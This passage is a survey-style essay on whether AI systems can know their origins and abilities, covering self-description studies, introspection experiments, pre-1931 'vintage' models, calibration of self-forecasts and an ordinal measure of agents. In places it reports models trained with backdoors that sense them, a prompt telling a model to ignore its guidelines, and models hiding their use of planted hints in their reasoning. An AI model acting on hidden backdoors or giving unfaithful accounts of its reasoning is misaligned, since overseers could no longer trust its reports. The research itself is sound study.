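The harder case is a designer who wants to deceive. The robot can consistently suspect that engineers made up some of its beliefs. If its stored map shows a door where its camera and its bumper both detect a wall, for example, it could conclude that someone had altered the map. It also can't reasonably give the hypothesis that some of its beliefs were made up a prior of zero, because researchers already use training to replace particular beliefs in language models. But if it concluded that engineers had made up everything it believes,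 it would lose its evidence that there were engineers, much as in Carroll's argument.

### Sentences about itself

A designed system has three possible sources of evidence about its origins. Its training text may have contained statements about it, training may have left traces in its behaviour or internal numbers, and introspection might reveal something about its present state that no outsider could learn in the same way.

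The AI researcher Owain Evans remarked on the podcast AXRP (2025) that when a language model states that it has some goal, people tend to assume the statement came from its training data. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such statements through two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published many intermediate versions. Pythia was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. Šekrst asked it about its inner life in several ways and sampled 42,500 continuations. Only 62 described the speaker as an AI, and she read them and found that all were accidental. Pythia usually continued as if the question were addressed to a human, such as someone discussing meditation.

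Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to learn to call itself an AI from the chatbot transcripts in its training data, but it mostly did not. Before any training as an assistant, it produced 765 first-person descriptions of an AI. However, 74 per cent of them came from a prompt to continue a story about a chatbot, where it could write in the chatbot's voice without describing itself.

This changed when OLMo's makers fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. These consisted mainly of example dialogues between a user and an assistant. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appeared at each stage:

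| Text | Occurrences per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) |
|---|---|
| Pythia's training text | 0 |
| Close match to OLMo 2's main training text | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for fine-tuning | 2,664 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers, used afterwards | 4,907 |

After training on four trillion tokens of general text, the model gave a first-person description of an AI in 1.8 per cent of its continuations. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue raised that share to 31.1 per cent. The share also depended on the dialogue format. When Šekrst removed the invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the finished model's share fell from 33.8 to 5.2 per cent.

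She argues that a statement is evidence about a system's own state only if the "I" in it refers to that system and the state helped to produce the statement. The finished OLMo model often failed to describe itself. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. It denied being conscious 23 times out of 25, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious 19 times out of 25. Neither answer is evidence, since the wording of the question largely determined which one it gave. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so much larger models might be more consistent.

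Her argument is strongest for statements about inner states, which the people who wrote the dialogues had no way to check. They did know that they were writing lines for a language model, so a model that repeats "I am a language model" is passing on what they told it, much as most of us know our date of birth because someone told us. This can be a good way to learn about one's origins, but only if the statement is true of the system that learns it. Assistants from other companies have sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because their training text included its answers. A model cannot determine from such a sentence alone whether it is the intended subject. Shen's "my name" field solved this problem by having a person fill it in.

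*Taken Out of Context* (2023) had earlier shown that models can also act on such statements. Researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. When a prompt gave that chatbot's name, some models answered in German, though they had seen no examples of it doing so.

### Traces of training

A system might also learn about its training from its effects. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. When they asked a model trained to choose the riskier option in economic decisions about itself, it said it was inclined to take risks. Another model, trained to write computer code with security flaws, said that its code was insecure. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) lists the study among several in which models describe tendencies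 acquired in training.

Betley and colleagues also trained models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor even without the trigger present, but they couldn't state the trigger directly. Such a model has recovered something about its training, since the simplest explanation of a strange and specific habit is often that someone put it there. However, a model could describe itself as a risk-taker without knowing that people had trained it to be one.

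Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for something closer to a date. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with a nonsense string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. They split the names into six groups and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each group in turn. Then they asked it a question of a kind it hadn't seen in training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

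When the researchers averaged the activations for each group and plotted the results, the six points lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate the first group from the last. The probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time on names it had not been trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It couldn't separate the groups if the model had learned all six mixed together.

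The trace seems mainly to record how recently the model trained on something. Training the model again on one of the earlier groups moved that group's point to the most recent end of the line. But recency can't explain everything, because after thirty more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe still separated the first group from the last about 63 per cent of the time. Differences in activation size or the model's confidence didn't explain most of the effect.

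A probe is an outside instrument, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model itself could use the trace. They trained a model on two groups of names, fine-tuned it to say which group some of the names came from, and asked it about the rest. It was right 79.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the information is available to the model's own processing, but nobody knows whether a model would use it without labelled examples. The trace for individual training examples was much weaker. A probe correctly identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and further mixed training removed that trace entirely.

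A record of this kind could help a little with forgotten evidence. It might show that the model acquired a belief late in training, along with several others on the same subject. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use this to recognise beliefs that someone had implanted. But a late belief may well be a correction, and the record doesn't show whether the belief came from an encyclopedia or a joke.

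### Could an outsider have known as much?

The risk-taking model may describe itself correctly without introspecting. A second model could read the same risky choices and reach the same conclusion, just as an outsider can learn from the gauguine's guesses. To test for introspection, researchers need to compare the model with an outsider that has the same evidence.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this in four steps:

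1. Record how a model, M1, responds to thousands of prompts. For example, ask it to continue the series "1, 4, 6".
2. Train M1 to answer questions about its own responses, such as whether its next number would be even or odd.
3. Train a different model, M2, on the same questions and answers about M1.
4. Ask both models about M1's responses to new sets of prompts.

If M1 predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does, it must be using something other than the record of that behaviour. When M1 was Llama 70B and M2 was GPT-4o, M1 was 17 percentage points more accurate, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The researchers then changed M1's behaviour with further training, and its predictions changed to match, even though nobody had trained it on new facts about itself. They suggest that M1 may work out its response internally and then check whether that response has the property it was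 asked about.

Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, but the ability was narrow. The models struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of questions about what a model is and its situation.

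M1 might also have an advantage because it resembles itself more than M2 does. Your twin might predict your choices better than a stranger who studied you, without having any access to your mind. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with near-twins. They asked 21 open models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to predict words, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model gave to the text. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. However, the models they tested had no special training in describing themselves, so the two results don't contradict each other.

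Inference from surface clues can also look like introspection. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose their words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a model can write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature, but a third party can do the same by reading the sentence, because a wild sentence suggests a high temperature.

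To get round this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the models' internal states directly. He recorded the pattern of activations that represents a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated task, and compared the model's account of its own state with the change he had made. A reader of the conversation would see no sign of the concept. In some cases the models noticed the added concept and named it correctly. Some could also use a record of what they had intended to say to tell their own words from words that Lindsey had inserted into their responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the results varied with how the developers had trained each model.

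Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that experiments of this kind show as much as they seem to. They found that models can't reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input. A model might therefore detect that something is unusual without detecting that the change was internal. They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did equally well, so the models needn't have used their internal states.

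Models' explanations of their own answers are also unreliable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned this in only a minority of their written reasoning. It describes the evidence for privileged access to internal states as mixed. The best evidence comes from narrow abilities, such as predicting a short answer or sometimes naming an added concept, and even there the explanation is disputed.

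None of these abilities gives a model direct knowledge of its past. A model that knows its next number would be even knows something about its present state, but many training histories could have produced that state. To learn about its origins, it has to infer which history best explains that state. Binder and colleagues mention one way to do this, which is to draw conclusions from the extent of the model's knowledge. A model that could describe events in every year up to 1930 and almost none afterwards might infer that its sources stopped there, and then consider what kind of thing learns from sources that all stop on the same date.

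### A model from before computers

There are now models in exactly that position. Evans, in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposed training models only on text from before a chosen date, and several groups have done so:

| Model | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B (2025) | 80 billion tokens, with different versions ending between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM (2026) | 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913 | 7.24 billion |
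| Talkie (2026) | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 | 13 billion |

The figures for Ranke-4B come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish text from before 1918. A model like this has never read about language models, so if it worked out what it was, it couldn't be repeating a written description of them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these models can infer what it is. Researchers have tested them for other things. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests TypewriterLM on 2,344 historical events to see what it knows and whether that includes anything too recent. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the knowledge and style of past periods. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measures how surprising later events are to its model, and reports that the model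 could write very simple programs in a modern programming language after seeing a few examples.

Pythia's 62 accidental statements, the closest thing to a result, suggest that training on a large amount of text isn't enough to make a model start describing itself as a machine. But Šekrst didn't give Pythia evidence about its situation and ask it to draw a conclusion, and the version she sampled had only 410 million parameters.

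A test with a vintage model would need training data free of modern influence. Talkie knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because Levine and colleagues' filter missed some later text. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a modern assistant, to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. After this training, an early version spoke in lists. A model could also learn from such training to talk about itself as an assistant does.

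The old text itself contains another clue. People wrote about mechanical minds well before 1931, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", had appeared in English by 1923. A vintage model that called itself a robot might be borrowing from the play. The test would therefore have to ask for conclusions that no book of the time contained, and could run as follows:

1. Tell the model true facts about its situation, one at a time, without naming the explanation. It answers a long letter in seconds. It remembers no childhood and no previous conversation. It can quote thousands of books, but its knowledge stops at the end of 1930.
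2. After each fact, ask how probable it is that the writer of its replies is a person, a team of clerks, a machine or something else.
3. Ask for predictions that people can check, such as whether it will remember this conversation tomorrow, or what will happen if someone sends the same letter to two copies of it.
4. Repeat the test with facts about a human letter-writer. A model that calls itself a machine whatever the facts are isn't inferring anything.
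5. Present the original facts as being about a stranger. If the model concludes that the stranger is a machine but still describes itself as a person, it has solved the puzzle without applying the answer to itself, like Perry before he looked in his own cart.
6. Give the same facts to another model and ask about the first one. If it does equally well, the first model has reasoned from evidence that anyone could use, and introspection has added nothing.

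The facts would have to be strong to overcome a very low prior. Suppose the model thinks there is one chance in a million that a machine could write its replies. It then learns that it has answered the same letter twice, in separate conversations, with the same three hundred words. If a machine would do this half the time and a person one time in ten million, the odds in favour of a machine rise to about 5 to 1. A model that had never considered such a machine would need to think of the hypothesis before any evidence could support it.

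A failure would be hard to interpret without a comparison, because the model might simply be bad at reasoning. Levine and colleagues have already trained a modern twin of Talkie, which has the same design but was trained on text from the web. If the twin used the facts well and Talkie didn't, the difference might come from their training text. But the twin's training text includes many descriptions of language models, so its success would not show that it could have come up with such a description without them.

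## How could it judge its abilities and its standing among other agents?

A language model that has worked out it is a machine, or a robot that knows which factory built it, may still not know what it can do. If a failed attempt to lift a heavy crate might wreck the robot's arm, the robot needs to estimate its chance of success before it tries.

### Calibration

Suppose the robot gives a forecast before each of 100 lifts, and the engineers record what happens:

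| Forecast | Lifts | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 30% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A perfectly calibrated robot would succeed in 90 per cent of the lifts to which it gave a 90 per cent chance. This robot is overconfident by 20 percentage points in every row. But its forecasts are still useful, because it succeeds more often when it is more confident. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this property sensitivity. It can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random forecasts score 0.5 on average, perfect ones score 1, and this robot's score 0.74.

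If the robot subtracted 20 points from every forecast, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its sensitivity would still be 0.74. If it forecast 46 per cent for every lift, it would also be calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help it choose between crates.

Overconfidence reduces an agent's earnings when failures lose money. Suppose the robot earns a dollar for each success, loses one for each failure, and attempts every lift it thinks is more likely than not to succeed. It attempts 80 lifts and earns 8 dollars using its original forecasts, but attempts only the 40 easiest and earns 16 dollars using the corrected ones.

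### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, although Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

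In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each. They gained a dollar for each success, lost one for each failure, and could see their earlier results. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that each model had a 50 per cent chance of solving, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted nearly all the contracts at first, then learned to accept about half, and its profits rose. It could tell easier tasks from harder ones from the start and didn't get better at this, but the ability was little use while it accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Even after repeated failures, every model expected to succeed more than half the time. These forecasts were the main problem, since the models' decisions mostly made sense given what they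 expected.

In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and made a new forecast after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the task while another estimated its chance of success. The table gives the average estimates at four points:

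| Model | Actual success | Before starting | Three-quarters through | After finishing | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Here confidence fell during the task, and Claude's went from too high to too low, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier study grew more confident. The tasks and models differed, and reading someone else's unfinished work may also encourage more doubt than doing the work oneself. The doubt was almost useless for predicting failure, because confidence fell about as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on those it failed.

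The second copy gave lower estimates when asked to look for bugs than when asked to check the solution. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad solutions. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad solutions than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

More capable models make the same mistake on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62 per cent, but it settled only nine, or 10 per cent. Its sensitivity was 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance,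 and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to give it first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

Choosing its own problems probably made the model look more overconfident than it would have on a random sample. If an agent's forecasts contain errors, the tasks with the highest forecasts will tend to be ones it has overestimated. A robot that always picks the job it rates most likely to succeed will therefore tend to succeed less often than it predicts, even if its forecasts are right on average over all jobs.

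*Blind Spots* (2026) also asked models to forecast their success before they attempted computer tasks. Every model was overconfident, and selection can't explain this because researchers chose the tasks. On one set of tasks, the gap between forecast and success rate ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

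### Learning to make better forecasts

Part of the cause may be how developers train models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, training GPT-4 on human feedback made the probabilities it gave to its answers less accurate, possibly because such training favours confident responses. Developers can instead reward accurate forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, gave a small model this reward for its forecast at each step of a task:

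reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the forecast, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 0.3, a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.43 on average, while a forecast of 0.3 gets 0.79, the highest possible average, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating.

On simulated household tasks described in text, this training reduced the average gap between forecasts and success rates from 0.42 to less than 0.12. From the first step, the model could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. So it had learned which tasks were hard for it, but little about how its current attempt was going.

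Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training, and the correlation between their forecasts and their accuracy was 0.73 on new topics afterward. Part of the gain may come from a change in measurement, because the later forecasts were read from the models' internal activations rather than stated as a number.

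On questions unlike those in training, the forecasts mainly tracked how consistently a model would answer. For a competent model, consistency is a good guide to accuracy. But it fails when the model has learned something false, because the model then gives the same wrong answer every time and forecasts success. A robot with a wrongly scaled ruler would have the same problem. Repeating a measurement wouldn't reveal the error, so the robot would have to compare the ruler with something else.

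### Environments that simulate the agent

Sometimes an agent's success depends on what it would do in a situation that never arises. For example, engineers might simulate the robot beside an unlocked medicine cabinet before deciding which rooms it may enter. If the robot wants access to more rooms, it has to know how it would behave beside the cabinet.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that can run a copy of the agent and base rewards on what the copy does. They call these extended environments. In one example, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button:

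| Room | What earns +1 | What earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Pressing it | Not pressing it |
| No button | Being an agent that would not have pressed a button there | Being an agent that would have pressed it |

Pressing a button always brings an immediate reward, but an agent that presses every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, while one that never presses averages +0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs for 100,000 steps, and the programs' average rewards ranged from −0.24 to −0.50. The programs learned from the results of their actions, but in a room without a button, nothing they did there affected the reward.

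An agent could do well in this environment by luck, for instance if its motor for pressing buttons were broken. Alexander and colleagues therefore propose averaging over all suitable extended environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

self-reflection score = sum over environments of 2^(−length of shortest program) × total reward

The new measure adapts an existing measure of intelligence that uses ordinary environments. Under it, two agents that would always act identically in ordinary environments can score differently, because an extended environment can depend on what they would do after a history that neither would ever produce.

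Their argument that a high score requires self-reflection is informal, and one of their own results raises a doubt about it. They modify an agent so that it checks whether it would have taken the actions in its apparent history. If not, it repeats one fixed action forever. In ordinary environments the check never fails, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. But in their experiments the modification seems to improve some agents' scores in certain extended environments. They explain that the modification makes the simulated agent's behaviour simpler, so the rewards become easier to predict. The modified agent does examine its own past, but its higher score comes partly from this simpler behaviour rather than from better self-understanding.

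### Ranking agents in an empty room

An agent that can forecast its own success still doesn't know how it compares with others. Comparing results works only if the agents have attempted the same tasks. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander removes the tasks and imagines each agent in an empty room, listing true statements forever. He ranks agents by the finite and infinite ordinals they can name, using computer programs to represent the ordinals.

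Call a program valid if everything it prints is a valid program. A program that prints nothing meets this condition automatically, and every other valid program builds on ones already known to be valid. The ordinal of a valid program is the smallest one larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints:

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "Stop" | The program for 0 | 1 |
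| Print the program for 1 | The program for 1 | 2 |
| Start with "Stop". Print it, put a print command around it, and repeat forever | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω (omega), the first infinite ordinal |
| Print the program for ω | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| Start with the program for ω. Print it, put a print command around it, and repeat forever | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω · 2 |

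Another loop can print the programs for ω, ω · 2, ω · 3 and so on, which gives ω². Each advance comes from noticing a pattern and writing one program that covers all of it. No program can print every valid program and nothing else. Such a program would itself be valid, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would be larger than itself.

An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid program. The agent must know that the program is valid, so it can't raise its level by writing down programs at random. It also can't know a valid program for its own level, because its level would then be higher.

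### Vouching for another agent

Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and knows that everything B claims is true. Alexander proves that A must then have the higher level:

1. A uses B's code to write a program N, which runs B and prints every program that B claims is valid.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything N prints is valid.
3. By the definition of a valid program, A knows that N is valid too.
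4. N's ordinal is the smallest one larger than all the ordinals B can name, which is B's level. A can name this ordinal, so A's level is higher.

In Alexander's terms, one agent can "totally endorse" another only if its own level is higher. An agent therefore can't totally endorse itself, which agrees with Reinhardt's result that a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. For the same reason, two agents can't totally endorse each other.

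A chain in which each agent endorses the next also can't go on forever, because the levels would keep decreasing, and ordinals can't decrease forever. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

If A understands the theorem, it can infer from endorsing B that it ranks above B. But A can never identify an equal or a superior this way, and B might still rank lower even if A doesn't endorse it. A higher level also doesn't mean that A knows everything B knows. Alexander compares his measure to IQ, which ranks people even though each may be better at different things. A robot that could run a hospital but had never considered ordinals would have a level of zero.

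### Can a machine design its superior?

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Alexander thinks his theorem gives some reason to doubt this. A designer would presumably know the code of the machine it designs, and would want that machine not to believe mathematical falsehoods. If the designer knows the new machine's code and knows that it is truthful, the new machine must have a lower level than the designer. Such a chain of designers can't continue forever, even if we reject his measure.

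He allows one exception. Two machines could each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem wouldn't prevent the third from ranking above both.

The argument assumes that designers can vouch for their designs, but often they can't. A company that trains a language model has a complete copy of the program, but no proof that everything the model says about mathematics is true. The company can still test the model and find that it does better than the previous one.

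A machine that can read its own program could also make a superior by adding one axiom to a copy of itself. It first uses its code to write a second program, which prints everything the machine knows to be valid. The axiom states that this second program is valid. If the original machine is truthful, the axiom is true and the copy has a higher level than the original. The original knows exactly how it built the copy, but it can't prove that the copy is truthful.

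The theorem therefore limits guaranteed improvement, much as Löb's theorem does for a robot trying to prove its replacement safe, but it doesn't limit improvement by trial and error. The measure also ignores speed, because it gives every agent unlimited time. A new machine that reached its maker's conclusions a million times faster would have the same level as its maker, though people who worry about an intelligence explosion would probably consider that a large improvement.

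### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In practice, agents have to judge one another without proofs. In a game that economists have used for decades, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. A player's guess can show what it thinks of its opponents.

If everyone else guesses at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. At the k-th step of this reasoning, the best guess is

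50 × (2/3)^k

This gives 50, 33, 22, 15, 10 and so on towards 0, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. But a player who guesses 0 when the others don't follow the reasoning will usually lose.

In a large group, a sensible player guesses two-thirds of the average it expects, so we can infer that expectation from its guess. A guess of 20 suggests that it expects an average of 30, and a guess of 0 suggests that it expects everyone else to guess 0. We can't tell from one guess whether a player who guesses 33 expects the others to reason poorly or can't reason any further itself. But if the same player guesses 20 against one group and 0 against another, it can evidently follow the reasoning to the end, and the difference reflects how well it expects each group to reason.

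### What language models guess

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave this game to 28 language models. The prompts told them that they were playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". Each model played fifty times against each kind of opponent, making 4,200 trials. These are some of the median guesses:

| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs "like you" |
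|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classed 21 of the models as self-aware because their guesses were clearly lower against AIs than against humans. A typical model in this group had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

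There is strong evidence that the models expect more of AIs than of humans. Typical human guesses are between 22 and 33, so a guess of about 20 against humans is sensible. But a model could guess differently against humans and AIs without having any view of itself. GPT-4.1 nano's guesses don't show a lack of self-knowledge either, since it may have learned that 0 is the textbook answer.

Only the last two columns can provide evidence about the self, and the difference between them is small. On average, the 21 models' medians fell by 1.15 points when the opponents changed from other AIs to AIs "like you". In 13 of the models the median didn't change, mostly because it was already 0. Kim points out that a median of 0 leaves no room for a lower guess, and that the results may depend on the wording. The description of the results also calls the AI opponents "advanced", but that word isn't in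 the prompts printed in the methods section. If the models saw it, it would have suggested that their opponents were good at the game.

A model could also guess lower against AIs "like you" than against "other AI models" because the second group might include old and weak ones. A capable model told that its opponents resemble it can rule those out without believing that it is better than other capable models.

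### Self-assessment or hearsay?

The models could have learned all of this from text. People have written a great deal about how humans usually play this game and why perfectly rational players should guess 0. They have also long described machines as coldly logical. A model that combined these ideas would guess about 20 against humans and 0 against machines, even if it had no information about its own abilities.

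People seem to hold the same opinion of machines. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) had people play a three-person version of the game against ChatGPT and Claude, and found that they expected these opponents to be rational. But the versions they faced, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both guessed 50, a less rational choice than people expected.

Kim's figures let us check whether the models judged one another accurately. If all 28 had played a single game with the guesses they made against other AIs, the average would have been about 8.6, and the winning number just under 6. The twelve models that usually guessed 0 against AIs but not against humans therefore overestimated this group. They might have been right about a group of only the strongest models.

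A model gets better evidence from judging actual work than from a label such as "AI". On 25 of their software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each assess solutions by both models. GPT gave its own solutions a 74 per cent chance of working and Gemini's 51 per cent. Gemini gave its own 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. They interpret GPT's ratings as a preference for its own work, but both models rated GPT's solutions higher, and GPT succeeded more often over all 100 tasks. The two models may have known which of them was better while greatly overestimating both. This is only a possibility, because there were so few tasks and the judges could barely tell good solutions from bad ones.

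To test whether a model is assessing itself or repeating what it has read, researchers could change its ability without telling it, as Binder and colleagues changed their models' behaviour. They could train one copy to play the two-thirds game badly, leave a second copy unchanged, and ask each to predict the average guess among a hundred copies of itself and among other AI models. If the first copy raised its prediction only for copies of itself, its answer would depend on its changed ability. If both copies still predicted 0, they would probably be repeating what people say about machines.
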